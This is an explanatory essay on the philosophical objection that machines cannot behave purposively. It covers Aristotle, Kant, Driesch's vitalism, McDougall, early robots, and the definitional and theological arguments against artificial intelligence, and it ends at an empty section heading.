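# Can machines have purposes? The vitalist objection and the attribution of goals to artefacts

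## What is the objection, and what do its terms mean?

A long-standing objection to artificial intelligence holds that machines cannot behave purposively. On this view, a chess program does not want to win and a homing torpedo does not try to hit a ship, even if they appear to, because only living things, or only persons, can aim at an end. The dispute is much older than computers. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the comparison between organisms and artefacts back to Aristotle and describes how new kinds of machine repeatedly revived it, from Renaissance clocks and automata to the engines of the 19th century and the computers of the 20th. The dispute continues, and *Will AI Succeed?*, a defence of the "yes" position, devotes a section to "vitalistic arguments".

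### The argument and its four versions

Put briefly, the argument runs:

1. Purposive behaviour requires X, and only living things (or only persons) have X.
2. Machines do not have X.
3. So machines do not behave purposively. They only appear to pursue goals.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Objectors have used X to stand for at least four different things, and which premise looks weak depends on which of them is meant.

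For vitalists, X is a vital principle, something non-mechanical that directs growth and action and that no arrangement of matter supplies. The embryologist Hans Driesch called his version "entelechy". This is an empirical claim, and it fails if ordinary physical mechanisms produce the behaviour that vitalists invoked the principle to explain.

The definitional version takes X to be personhood and rests on the meaning of words. *Can Machines Think*, an article in the journal *Philosophy*, observes that people usually reserve "thinking" for human beings, who also sense, feel and will. If "purpose" and "intelligence" likewise apply only to persons, no machine can have either, however it behaves. No experiment could refute this, so a critic would have to show that competent speakers or the sciences use the words more widely, or that the restriction settles only a question of vocabulary.

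Many present-day objectors argue that having purposes requires a living organisation, in which the parts and activities of a system produce and maintain one another. They do not appeal to a vital principle or rest their case on definitions. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares living with algorithmic systems and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. To refute this version, a critic would need either a clear case of goal pursuit without that kind of organisation or a machine that has it.

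X can also be ownership of the goal. On this version of the objection, a machine serves a purpose, but the purpose belongs to its maker or user, as a letter's message belongs to its writer. A critic must either give an example of an artefact with a goal that nobody gave it or argue that a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own.

Refuting one of these versions does not refute the others. A torpedo that follows a dodging ship counts against the view that only an entelechy could produce such behaviour, but not against the claim that the torpedo's purpose is really the navy's. An objector who switches versions can therefore seem to escape a refutation that in fact succeeded. The versions also differ on which things have purposes. A cat stalking a mouse has a living organisation (and, if Driesch was right, an entelechy), but it is not a person, so anyone who holds the definitional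 version strictly must deny purpose to the cat as well as the machine.

### Functions, goals and whose they are

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or action by the end it serves or aims at, and also the study of such ends. The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) gives an example of a teleological explanation: "Bees huddle together for the sake of keeping warm". An artefact is a thing that an agent makes for some use, such as a knife or a computer program.

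A function is what a thing is for, whereas a goal is what a thing acts to bring about. A kitchen knife is for cutting, but it does nothing to bring cutting about. Okasha (2022) makes the same point in *Goal Attributions in Biology*: we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only activities, processes, and the things that engage in them can have goals. A cat stalking a mouse has a goal. It crouches, waits, and changes course when the mouse does. A thermostat is harder to classify. Its bimetallic strip has the function of gauging temperature, but Tugby suggests that the whole device is arguably a goal-directed system.

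Philosophers disagree about how functions relate to goals. Tugby defends the view that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to, which would make goals the more basic notion. But a behaviour's function can differ from its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He argued that experiments with artificial light show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks avoiding predators is the more likely benefit, but agrees that a behaviour can aim at one thing and owe its survival value to another that accompanies it.

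So pointing to a machine's function does little to show that the machine has goals of its own, since nobody denies that a thermostat is for keeping a room warm. The dispute is almost entirely about whether one may move from "the goal of the switching is 20 degrees" to "the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees". Okasha describes the same move for animals. Instead of saying that the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer climes, one can say that reaching warmer climes is the *swallow's* goal, and nothing changes.

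That step depends on where a purpose comes from. A purpose is extrinsic if a thing has it only because a maker or user assigns it, and intrinsic if it belongs to the thing itself, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Nahas uses the knife to illustrate extrinsic purpose and contrasts it with organisms, whose own activity appears directed towards their growth, survival and reproduction. The cat hunts the mouse for its own ends. If a farmer keeps the cat to control vermin, it also has an extrinsic purpose, and the two will usually coincide. The householder chooses the thermostat's target temperature, which is why objectors class its purpose with the knife's even though its behaviour is more like the cat's.

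This distinction is independent of the one between functions and goals. The cat's claws have a function and no goal, yet no maker or user gave them that function.

### Aristotle and Kant on organisms and artefacts

Aristotle says in the *Physics* that things that exist by nature have within themselves a source of motion and rest. Beds and coats have "no innate impulse to change". A bed falls to the ground because of the earthy stuff in it, not because it is a bed. Aristotle borrows Antiphon's example of a planted bed. If the rotting wood sent up a shoot, wood would come up and not another bed, whereas human beings come from human beings.

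Aristotle also held that natural processes happen for the sake of ends, and he described the rival view. On that view, front teeth may come up sharp and molars broad by necessity, just as rain falls without falling *in order to* make the corn grow, and creatures whose parts happened to suit them may have survived while the others perished. Aristotle replied that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, that coincidences are not so regular, and that whatever is not a coincidence must be for an end. Darwin later supplied a third possibility, that inheritance and natural selection together can produce parts that are regular and well fitted to their use without anyone or anything having aimed at them.

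Aristotle holds that ends in nature need no planner. Spiders make webs and swallows build nests without deliberating, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He adds that craft does not deliberate either, and that if the art of ship-building were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. This matters for machines because it makes the difference between a ship and a tree depend on where the directing principle lies. The distinction is not between the living and the lifeless, since Aristotle counts fire and earth as natural, along with animals. A thermostat that switches a heater automatically looks like a small case of art put into the material. An Aristotelian could answer that the thermostat's strip bends because it is metal, not because it is part of a thermostat, just as a bed falls because of the earth in it. That answer becomes harder to defend the more a machine's behaviour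 depends on its design rather than its material.

The other classic source is Kant's *Critique of Judgement* of 1790. Kant first sets aside the purpose a thing has by being useful to something else. In his example, the retreating sea left sandy soil that suits pine trees, but the sand is a means only if the pines are themselves purposes of nature. A chain of uses has to end in something that is not merely useful. The version of the objection that credits a machine's purposes to its maker rests on a similar thought.

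Kant is more interested in a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself", such as a tree. A tree produces another tree of the same kind. It also produces itself as an individual, by turning foreign matter into its own substance as it grows. And its parts keep one another alive. The tree makes its leaves, but repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

Kant draws two conditions from this. The parts of the thing must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets the first condition, since each wheel is there for the sake of the others, but it fails the second, because no wheel produces another. A watch also does not make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. In an organism, by contrast, "every part is reciprocally purpose, [end] and means".

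Kant's conclusion is more cautious than later uses of it suggest. He thought no human reason could hope to understand the production of even a blade of grass through mechanical causes alone. But he attributed this to the way human understanding works, and he explicitly declined to infer that mechanical production of an organism is impossible. For him, the idea of a natural purpose is "regulative", meaning that it guides the study of organisms without stating what produces them. He also objected to the two obvious vitalist moves, endowing matter itself with life and attaching a soul to it, so his account offers no vital principle.

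The shortcomings Kant finds in the watch all concern making and mending, and the passage does not discuss behaviour such as stalking a mouse. A machine could fail each of Kant's tests and still pursue something, unless self-production is what makes a goal a thing's own, and the comparison with a watch does not supply the argument that claim needs. The choice of a watch matters too. Nahas quotes a writer named Warren, who wrote in 1916: "There are machines and other machines". Nahas points out that arguments about whether organisms "really are" machines depend on which machines the disputants have in mind, and that the examples keep changing.

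### Backward causation and the word "teleonomy"

Early modern philosophers distrusted explanation by ends. Francis Bacon complained that the search for final causes (Aristotle's "that for the sake of which") held up the search for physical ones, and René Descartes thought humans could not discover God's purposes. Another worry, still familiar, is about time. When a cat crouches in order to catch a mouse, the catch is supposed to explain the crouch, but it comes later. If explaining something means citing its cause, a later event seems to cause an earlier one.

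Tugby argues that the worry rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and the explanation of the crouch can likewise be correct even if the mouse escapes. An event that never happens cannot cause anything, backwards or forwards in time, so the explanation must concern something already present at the time of the crouch. Tugby concedes that it is hard to say what that is.

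For human action the answer is fairly easy. In Kant's example, the thought of future rent leads someone to build a house, and the thought comes before the house. Okasha reports that the philosopher Ernest Nagel saw the attraction of this "intentional view" but rejected it as a general account, because nothing in a tadpole turning into a frog much resembles a desire or a belief. Driesch's entelechy can be read as one attempt to supply a substitute, something non-mechanical that already directs the embryo's development.

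The worry about time does not support the objection against machines, because if it were sound, it would count against the cat's purposes as much as the thermostat's. The thermostat is easier to defend against this worry than the cat, since the dial's setting and the strip's temperature, both present facts, are enough to explain why the switch moves.

Biologists became wary of purposive language. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh recalled a time when his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but avoided saying that it came ashore *to* lay them. He proposed the word "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe a system as directed at an end without treating the end as a cause. He also meant the word to distinguish the goal-directedness of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

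Ernst Mayr changed the meaning of "teleonomic". In a 1974 definition that Nahas quotes, he called a process or behaviour teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". Okasha explains that, in Mayr's developed view, the program encodes an endpoint at which the process stops, as a salmon's homing stops at the stream where it hatched. The program exists before the process begins, so explaining the process does not require a cause in the future. Mayr had mainly genetic programs in mind, though he allowed for "open" ones that learning can modify. Unlike many writers, he reserved "purposive" for behaviour that an animal guides by a mental representation of its goal. He thought such behaviour was common among mammals and birds.

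Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed yet has no goal, and Okasha considers the reliance on a genetic program questionable. But it matters more for the argument about machines that Mayr dealt with the problem of time by borrowing the vocabulary of computing. The 1974 definition makes it hard to deny goals to a computer, which literally runs a program. Mayr's later account refers to an *evolved* program, which, read strictly, would exclude machines. But a program doesn't need to have evolved to avoid backward causation, because one that an engineer wrote last week also exists before the process it controls. Nahas argues instead that a goal has to be some agent's goal, so a theory modelled on artefacts leaves out what makes organisms purposive.

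## Why did vitalists think that no machine could act purposively?

Driesch (1908), in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, made the most careful case for vitalism. He gave three proofs that living things are not machines, based on the development of embryos, inheritance and human action. In each, he describes something that organisms do, argues that no machine of any kind or complexity could do it, and concludes that a non-mechanical factor is at work. Psi Encyclopedia's *Hans Driesch* dates his first statement of this view to 1899, eight years after the experiment he later based it on.

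### The sea-urchin experiments

Churchill's *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* describes how Wilhelm Roux's programme drew embryologists of the 1880s and 1890s away from comparing embryos and towards experimenting on them. Roux and August Weismann had each proposed that the nucleus of a fertilised egg contains a very complicated structure, and that each cell division shares out different portions of it until every cell has only the portion for the organ it will form. In 1888 Roux published a test of this idea. He killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo.

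Driesch tried something similar in 1891 with sea-urchin eggs, which survive rough handling. He shook embryos at the two-cell stage until one cell died or the two separated, then watched how a surviving cell developed. On the Roux–Weismann theory it should have become half a larva, and at first it seemed to be doing so. When an intact embryo would have had sixteen cells, it had eight, arranged like half an embryo. By the evening it was a hemisphere of about two hundred cells whose rim had begun to curl inwards, and by the next morning it was a small but complete hollow ball, swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected only half a gut to form, but the embryo became a complete larva, normal in everything but size.

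He then showed that one of the first four cells, or three of them together, can also form a whole larva. He also squeezed eggs between glass plates, which made the cells form a flat sheet of eight instead of two rings of four, so the nuclei had the wrong neighbours. If each nucleus held the portion for a particular organ, the larvae should have come out jumbled, but they were normal.

Some species behave differently. When a comb jelly embryo loses one of its first two cells, the other forms half an animal. Driesch and Thomas Hunt Morgan produced the same defects by cutting away part of the egg's protoplasm (here, the material outside the nucleus) while leaving the nucleus whole. Morgan also found that the surviving frog cell in Roux's experiment could form half an embryo if he left it alone, or a whole one if he turned it over. Driesch concluded that protoplasm has a simple built-in orientation,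 which he compared to that of tiny magnets, and that some eggs restore it after damage more readily than others. He therefore accepted that an egg has some physical structure but denied that it has enough to build an animal.

### The argument from cutting

Driesch saw that refuting one machine theory does not refute them all. He therefore defined a machine very broadly, as any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific effect. His argument then runs:

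1. An animal's body differs from place to place in all three dimensions. A machine that builds such a body must itself have a specific arrangement in three dimensions.
2. In some living systems, any large enough piece can form a whole.
3. If a machine does the forming, every such piece must contain a complete machine.
4. The possible pieces overlap, and they come in many sizes. So the same bit of tissue would have to be one component of the machine in one piece, a different component in the next piece, and so on almost without limit.
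5. The machine would then be the same in all its parts, which contradicts step 1.
6. So no machine does the forming.

His best example for step 2 was *Clavellina*, a sea squirt. He cut off the gill region and then cut that in two, in any direction he liked. The pieces that survived lost their structure, and each then formed a complete small sea squirt.

Driesch also considered two explanations without a built-in machine. He argued that outside signals could not determine what each part becomes, because the systems in question receive none. He also argued that the breakdown of some complex chemical could not explain the result, because a skeleton consists of one material yet has bones of many shapes. That left entelechy, a word he borrowed from Aristotle for something that has its end within itself.

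Driesch also argued from inheritance. All the eggs in an ovary descend from a single cell by repeated division, and he asked how an intricate three-dimensional machine could be divided hundreds of times and still be whole. If the machine forms only after the last division, something has to assemble it. If that is a second machine, the same question applies to it.

### The argument from conversation

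Driesch extended this argument from how bodies grow to what people and animals do, using an example that he first published in 1903. Two friends meet in the street, and one says, "my brother is seriously ill". The other gives a reply that fits the situation, and may, for instance, talk about how hard it would be to visit the brother if he is in America. If the first friend had said "mother" instead of "brother", the sounds would have been only very slightly different, but the reply would have changed completely. If he had said the same thing in French or German to a friend who knew both languages, the reply would have been the same even though nearly every sound was different.

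Each element of what a phonograph plays corresponds to an element of what it recorded. In conversation, however, the reply as a whole depends on the remark as a whole, or, as Driesch reluctantly put it, on the remark's meaning. He thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to imagine a machine that responds in this way.

Driesch also argued from memory. Whether a child grows up speaking English, German or French depends on what it hears. But a machine, he thought, is an arrangement of parts built for special purposes, so it makes no sense to suppose that chance events from outside could build one. A phonograph stores what happens to it but only gives back what it received, whereas a speaker breaks past experience into elements and recombines them to suit the occasion. Critics offered other physical analogies, such as an elastic ball altered by past use, or a mountain whose geological history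 affects how it erodes. Driesch replied that nobody says a mountain *acts* when the rain wears it down. He called the factor that directs action the "psychoid", to distinguish it from the entelechy that forms the body.

This argument has held up worst of the three, because machines now do what Driesch could not imagine a machine doing. A chatbot replies differently to news of a sick brother and a sick mother, but gives much the same reply whether the news comes in English, French or German. It learned to do this from text that it happened to receive in training, and it recombines that text rather than merely replaying it. Driesch cannot object that a chatbot does not understand the news or care about it, because he deliberately kept psychological terms out of his proof and rested it on the observable relation between stimulus and response.

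The chatbot does not affect the second part of Driesch's view of machines. He called an engine "useful" rather than purposeful, because he thought only events could be purposeful. The events inside a working engine are purposeful, but only because people make machines to serve human purposes. He called this "static" teleology, in which each process serves an end because of its place in an existing arrangement. "Dynamic" teleology belongs to a factor that itself works towards an end and creates such arrangements. Driesch found plenty of static teleology in organisms too. The eye works largely as a camera obscura, and the skeleton obeys the ordinary laws of statics. But he thought that an organism's entelechy built its eye, whereas a machine is arranged by someone else.

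### McDougall's marks of behaviour

The psychologist William McDougall defended the soul in *Body and Mind* (1911), but his account of purposive behaviour starts from what anyone can observe. In *Psychology* (1912) he contrasts a billiard ball with a guinea pig. The ball stays where someone puts it, and if pushed it rolls until it loses momentum or hits a cushion. A guinea pig taken from its hole and set down on the grass runs back. If pushed another way, it turns round, and if blocked, it tries to get over or around the obstacle until it succeeds or is exhausted.

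McDougall's main marks of behaviour are therefore persistent striving and a change of means when the first attempt fails. He finds them in a salmon's ascent of a river, in a wasp dragging a caterpillar to its nest and in a starfish righting itself. He even finds something closely analogous in a damaged embryo that returns to its normal course, which brings him close to Driesch. His *Outline of Psychology* (1923) gives a longer list:

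- The movement has a certain spontaneity.
- It continues after the stimulus that started it has gone.
- It varies in direction while it persists.
- It stops once it has brought about a particular kind of change.
- The animal prepares for the situation that its action is helping to produce.
- Its performance improves with repetition.
- The whole animal takes part, unlike in a reflex, which involves only a part.

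He thought that mechanism could not account for such behaviour, for several reasons. Machines that weave cloth or print newspapers seemed to him "coarse and ridiculously simple" beside a developing egg and, more importantly, they do not adjust to obstacles and find another way to the same result. He added that nobody had yet given a complete mechanical explanation of any organic function, even the secretion of a tear. He also objected that physiologists who treated the body as a mechanism could treat consciousness only as a mysterious by-product.

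The point about tears shows only how little physiologists knew in 1912, and McDougall did not claim more. He allowed that science might one day explain all seemingly purposive action mechanically, or discover signs of behaviour in the inorganic world. That makes his position easier to test than Driesch's, because if persistence and variation of means are the marks of purpose, an engineer can try to build something that has them.

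### The electric dog and Hull's robots

Around 1912 two American inventors, John Hays Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, built a machine that followed a light. Their "electric dog" was a box on wheels with two selenium cells for eyes and a partition between them. Selenium conducts electricity better when light falls on it. When one cell received more light than the other, a relay turned the steering wheel until the dog faced the light again. Someone carrying a lantern could lead it round a dark room.

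The physiologist Jacques Loeb had already explained in much the same way why some insects move towards light. Uneven light on the two sides of the body produces uneven muscle tension, which turns the animal until both sides receive the same amount of light. In *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (1918), he used Hammond's machine as support, arguing that there was no more reason to attribute sensations or curiosity to a light-seeking insect than to the machine.

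Loeb's argument implies that the insect lacks a purpose, not that the machine has one. A vitalist could accept it for the simplest reactions and still deny that it applies to action, which for Driesch depends on the individual's past. The dog had no memory. It also lacked most of McDougall's marks, since it did not look for the lantern when the light went out or get better at following. It did correct its course when its target moved, which a billiard ball cannot do. Miessner expected descendants of the dog to serve as weapons that pursued their targets at their master's will, and a vitalist would have stressed that the will was the master's.

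The American psychologist Clark Hull took on the problem of memory. Around 1930 he and his collaborators built electrical devices that imitated conditioned reflexes. In one, closing a switch lit a lamp, much as food makes a dog salivate. A second switch had no effect at first, but after the experimenter had closed both together several times, the second could light the lamp alone. If he then kept using only the second switch, it gradually stopped lighting the lamp. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930) Hull argued that chains of such learned connections could produce foresight and purposive behaviour, and he expected that machines could eventually have both. The reasoning behind his "robot approach" was that if a psychologist could build a machine that learned and acted purposively, purpose would need no non-physical cause.

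Hull's devices refute Driesch's claim that chance events from outside cannot shape how a machine responds, but they fall far short of answering the conversation example. Driesch had already said that association only supplies the material for judgement, and a lamp that comes on when it is supposed to shows only association. Hull had not yet demonstrated his larger claim about purpose. In 1943, a paper on feedback proposed a more general reply, an account of purpose that covered both animals and target-seeking machines.

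### Does entelechy explain anything?

Even if Driesch's case against machines had succeeded, he would still have needed to show that entelechy does better. He thought it explained things much as the constants of physics do, such as specific heat, which nobody perceives directly. But specific heat is a number, and a physicist who has measured it can predict how much a substance will warm when heated. Driesch denies that entelechy has any quantity, size or location, and admits that his account of it is so far a "complicated system of negations". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later made the same criticism using magnetism. Nobody can see a magnetic force either, but physicists have laws they can use to predict what magnets will do, and Driesch had no laws of entelechy.

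Driesch did try to explain how entelechy acts on matter. *Entelechy and Energy* (2024) argues that his vitalism was closely tied to the physics of his day, especially the energy physics of Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm. On his account, entelechy cannot create energy, but it can hold back chemical reactions that would otherwise happen and release them when needed. He compared it to James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which opens a door between two boxes of gas only for fast molecules, making the hotter box even hotter.

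This describes what kind of thing entelechy does but not when it will do it. Driesch believed that a mind that knew all the physical facts and all the entelechies could predict every action with certainty. But he gave no way to learn what an entelechy will do except by watching what the organism does. Saying "The half-embryo became whole because of its entelechy" therefore does little more than restate the result.

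Entelechy also fails to solve the problem that led Driesch to it. When he separated the two cells of one embryo and each became a larva, entelechy had to direct both. He answered that entelechy is not in space, so the idea of dividing it does not apply. This answer exempts entelechy from the objection he had raised against machines, but it does not explain how one directing factor comes to direct two bodies.

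### What later embryology found

Driesch's proof of entelechy depended on eliminating every alternative, but his list of alternatives was incomplete. He had ruled out signals from outside the embryo but gave too little weight to signals between its parts. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published experiments in which they moved a small piece of one newt embryo into another. The host's own tissue around the graft then helped to form much of a second body, so cells can evidently direct the development of other cells.

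Later biologists also found that the first step of his argument is false. A machine can build a complicated three-dimensional body without having a matching arrangement itself. Nearly every cell of an animal contains the same genes, and what a cell becomes depends partly on where it is. Lewis Wolpert illustrated this in 1969 with the French flag. In his example, the concentration of a chemical falls steadily from one end of a row of identical cells to the other. Every cell turns blue if the concentration is high, white if it is middling and red if it is low, so the row becomes a flag. If someone cuts the row in half, and each half re-establishes the full range from high to low, each half becomes a smaller flag.

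Driesch had come close to this. He wrote that the fate of any part depends on the size of the whole, the part's position and a constant, *E*, which he identified as entelechy. In Wolpert's model, a rule shared by all the cells takes the place of *E*. Before the chemical spreads through it, the row of cells can fairly be described as a machine that is "the same in all its parts", which Driesch had thought absurd.

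The second step is also too strong, at least for sea urchins. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from pole to pole, so each of the first four cells contains part of both ends. In the 1930s Sven Hörstadius separated the upper and lower halves. The upper half typically became a hollow ball with no gut, and the lower half often formed an abnormal larva with too much gut. A piece can form a whole larva if it contains enough of the egg's original polarity, which is the kind of physical structure that Driesch had conceded.

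### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann answered the argument from inheritance, although he was not writing about Driesch. In a 1948 lecture and in work published after his death, he described how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. The machine has three parts and carries a description of them. A constructor builds any machine for which it has a description, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller operates the other two in the right order. The constructor first uses the description to build new versions of all three parts. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then copy itself in the same way.

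Nothing in this process has to be divided and remain whole. The machine uses its description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy, so the description does not need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Living cells turned out to use DNA in a similar way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Driesch had asked what assembles the machine in each new egg if not another machine. Another machine can do this, and can pass on everything its offspring needs to reproduce in turn.

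Von Neumann's design does not answer the argument from cutting, because if someone cut his machine in two, neither half could be relied on to rebuild the rest. In 2020, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues came closer to matching Driesch's embryos in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. They simulated a grid of cells that all ran the same small neural network and responded only to their neighbours, and trained them to grow from a single cell into a picture of a lizard. With suitable training, the cells also regrew erased parts of the lizard. The lizard is only a pattern on a screen, but Driesch had claimed that *no* machine could restore itself in this way, so one example refutes his claim.

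### What is left without the vital principle

Driesch criticised his fellow vitalist Gustav Wolff for inferring vitalism directly from the fact that organisms adapt purposefully. Such adaptation, he said, proves only teleology, which is a broader idea than vitalism. He was right, but this distinction also counts against his own view. Someone who gives up entelechy can still believe that the guinea pig is trying to get home. All they lose is one reason for denying that a machine could ever try to do anything.

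McDougall's marks of purpose also remain usable, because he drew them from behaviour rather than from a theory of its cause. Both defenders of machine purpose and objectors can adopt them as tests, though an objector may reply that machines pass too few of them or that passing them is not enough.

Driesch's contrast between static and dynamic teleology is the hardest part of his case to dismiss. Nahas finds two questions in Kant, how intricate order can arise and why living things, unlike other ordered things, behave as if they had goals of their own. Entelechy was supposed to answer both. Genes, signals between cells and natural selection explain a great deal about how organisms come to have their structure, but this does not show that a machine's goals belong to the machine. The electric dog followed the lantern because Hammond and Miessner had wired it to, whereas the sea-urchin embryo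 had no such maker. Present-day objectors can draw that contrast without appealing to entelechy.

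## Is intelligence a feature of persons by definition, so that it cannot be artificial?

Driesch based his case against machines on experiments, and later experiments overturned much of it. Experiments can't refute the definitional objection in the same way. If by definition only persons can be intelligent, just as only unmarried men can be bachelors, then "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms.

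Writers who claim that intelligence belongs to persons by definition are usually defending a different claim. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists*, for example, the philosopher Robert Hanna (2023) calls the term "artificial intelligence" "simply an oxymoron", but only "to that extent", meaning insofar as computers are not intelligent in the sense that humans are. He then gives nine arguments for that conclusion, which he would not need if the meaning of the word settled the matter. One concerns functions that no computer can calculate, and another is that minds like ours require an organic body.

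Hanna also summarises an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. If they are right, the obstacle is mathematical and physical, not a matter of definition. Under their definition, which they take from the philosopher Max Scheler, a living organism is intelligent if it responds suitably and suddenly to a new situation without trial and error. Without the word "living", a machine could pass or fail this test. Landgrebe and Smith also credit parrots with intelligence, so they don't restrict it to persons.

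The standfirst of *The Fantasy of Conscious Machines*, a magazine column by the philosopher Raymond Tallis, comes closer to the claim that intelligence is by definition a feature of persons. It describes talk of artificial intelligence as neither intelligent "nor indeed, intelligible". But the column responds to a Google engineer who thought that the company's chatbot LaMDA had shown signs of sentience, and one can deny that a machine is sentient while granting that it is intelligent. For example, the neuroscientist Anil Seth is sceptical about machine consciousness but calls today's systems "arguably already intelligent" in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*.

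### Artificial light and artificial flowers

The word "artificial" can mean either that people made the real thing or that they made an imitation of it. Artificial light is real light, and tomatoes will grow under it, whereas artificial flowers are silk or plastic imitations that never set seed.

"Artificial" can mean imitation, as in "artificial flowers", or real but made by people, as in "artificial light". In the first sense, "artificial intelligence" is an accurate name for imitation intelligence. In the second, the phrase is contradictory only if the meaning of "intelligence" excludes anything that people make. Some words do exclude things on the basis of their origin. A brand-new antique is impossible, however well made, because "antique" implies age.

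Common definitions of "intelligence" do not mention where it comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence is the capacity to think extensively and well. Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, reports that various people support defining it as the ability to achieve complex goals. An objector may think both definitions leave out too much, but would then have to argue about what intelligence is.

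The grammar of the phrase also doesn't show which sense of "artificial" applies. We know that lamplight is light because physicists know what light is and lamps emit it, and that silk flowers are not flowers because a flower is the reproductive part of a plant. Sometimes even the noun doesn't settle the question. An "artificial diamond" may be a real diamond grown in a laboratory or a piece of cut glass, and a buyer has to test the stone to find out which. To know which sense applies to intelligence, we would already have to know what intelligence is and whether the machine has it.

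John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, defined the field's aim as getting machines to do things that we would call intelligent, or that would require intelligence, if human beings did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition avoids the question of whether such actions indicate intelligence when a machine does them.

The mathematician Alan Turing thought ordinary usage could not decide whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that if the answer lay in how people commonly use the words, we should look for it in a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He also predicted that usage would change enough by the end of the century for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The word "computer", once a job title for people who did calculations,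 was already changing its meaning, and Turing wrote "human computer" when he meant a person.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Turing's prediction that people would come to speak of machines as thinking fulfilled in one sense, since even people who deny that machines think will say that a computer is trying to find the printer. This is weak evidence, because people also say that a kettle sings. But anyone who appeals to the meaning of "intelligent" has to account for such usage. If they dismiss it as figurative, they need a reason that doesn't assume machines lack intelligence, since that is what they set out to prove.

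### Does only the whole person think?

Some philosophers restrict mental words in a more principled way. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can ascribe sensations, sight or consciousness only to a living human being and to "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker use this remark against colleagues who say that the brain thinks, decides or believes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call this the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. In their view, the person thinks rather than the brain, just as an aeroplane flies rather than its engines.

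Their reasoning depends on how we tell what someone believes. Suppose a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. We can say she thinks the cat is there, because she is doing what someone who thought so would do. Her brain can't toddle anywhere or look puzzled when there is no cat, so nothing it does would count as showing that belief.

Bennett and Hacker do not conclude from this argument that a computer can't think. They believe that ascribing psychological properties to computers is a mistake, but not a mereological one. A computer is not part of a person, and two of the wholes in their examples, an aeroplane and a clock, are artefacts. The argument counts against saying that one chip inside a chess computer wants to win, but not against saying that the whole computer does. A robot could certainly roll over to the sofa, look underneath and try the next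 room.

They argue separately that computers are like filing cabinets, which store information but remember nothing, and slide rules, which yield the result of a calculation but do not calculate. In their view, to calculate literally, one must grasp many concepts, know and follow rules, and understand operations, and computers "do not and cannot" do so.

The slide rule shows that a device can deliver correct answers without calculating, but its user has to decide which numbers to multiply and why. A computer that works out from a written problem which calculation is needed has taken over part of the user's job. Bennett and Hacker also treat knowledge as a complex set of abilities, and they identify an ability by what it enables one to do. On that view, it is hard to see why a machine that could do everything that shows a grasp of multiplication would not grasp multiplication. They could answer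 that only an animal's behaviour can show such a grasp, but they would then have to defend that restriction.

Wittgenstein's own view is less clear. In the *Blue Book* he said that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Yet he later wrote of "what resembles (behaves like)" a human being, which seems to leave room for a machine that behaves as people do. Oswald Hanfling reads it that way. He imagines that Edward, a respected colleague of many years, one day reveals that he is artificial, and he thinks we would not take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings. Douglas Long disagrees. In *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), he suggests that we would go on thinking Edward conscious only because we did not yet believe him, and that if Edward proved it by showing how easily he can be taken apart, we might well take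 back some of what we had said.

### The theological objection

Another argument that intelligence cannot be artificial is what Turing called the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which no engineer can supply and which God has given to every man and woman but not to any other animal or to machines.

Turing accepted none of this, but he answered in theological terms. He said he would find the argument more convincing if it classed animals with human beings, since living things differ more from lifeless ones than people do from other animals. He also thought the objection implied a limit on God's power. He argued that God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps after a mutation had given it a suitable brain, and could do the same for a machine. Turing added that people who built such machines would no more usurp God's power to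 create souls than parents do, since both would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing's reply works against anyone who thinks that a soul cannot inhabit a manufactured body. Believers have a further reason to avoid that position, because in Genesis God forms the first man out of dust. But the reply doesn't show that God would ever give a soul to a computer. Someone may believe, on the authority of scripture or a church, that God gives souls only to human beings, and Turing's appeal to omnipotence does not refute that belief. *God, souls, and Turing*, a paper defending the objection, argues that it is stronger than Turing and his successors supposed. However, a claim about what God has chosen to do is not a definition of intelligence, and it gives people who doubt that thinking requires a soul no reason to deny that machines think.

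### Ziff and Putnam on robots

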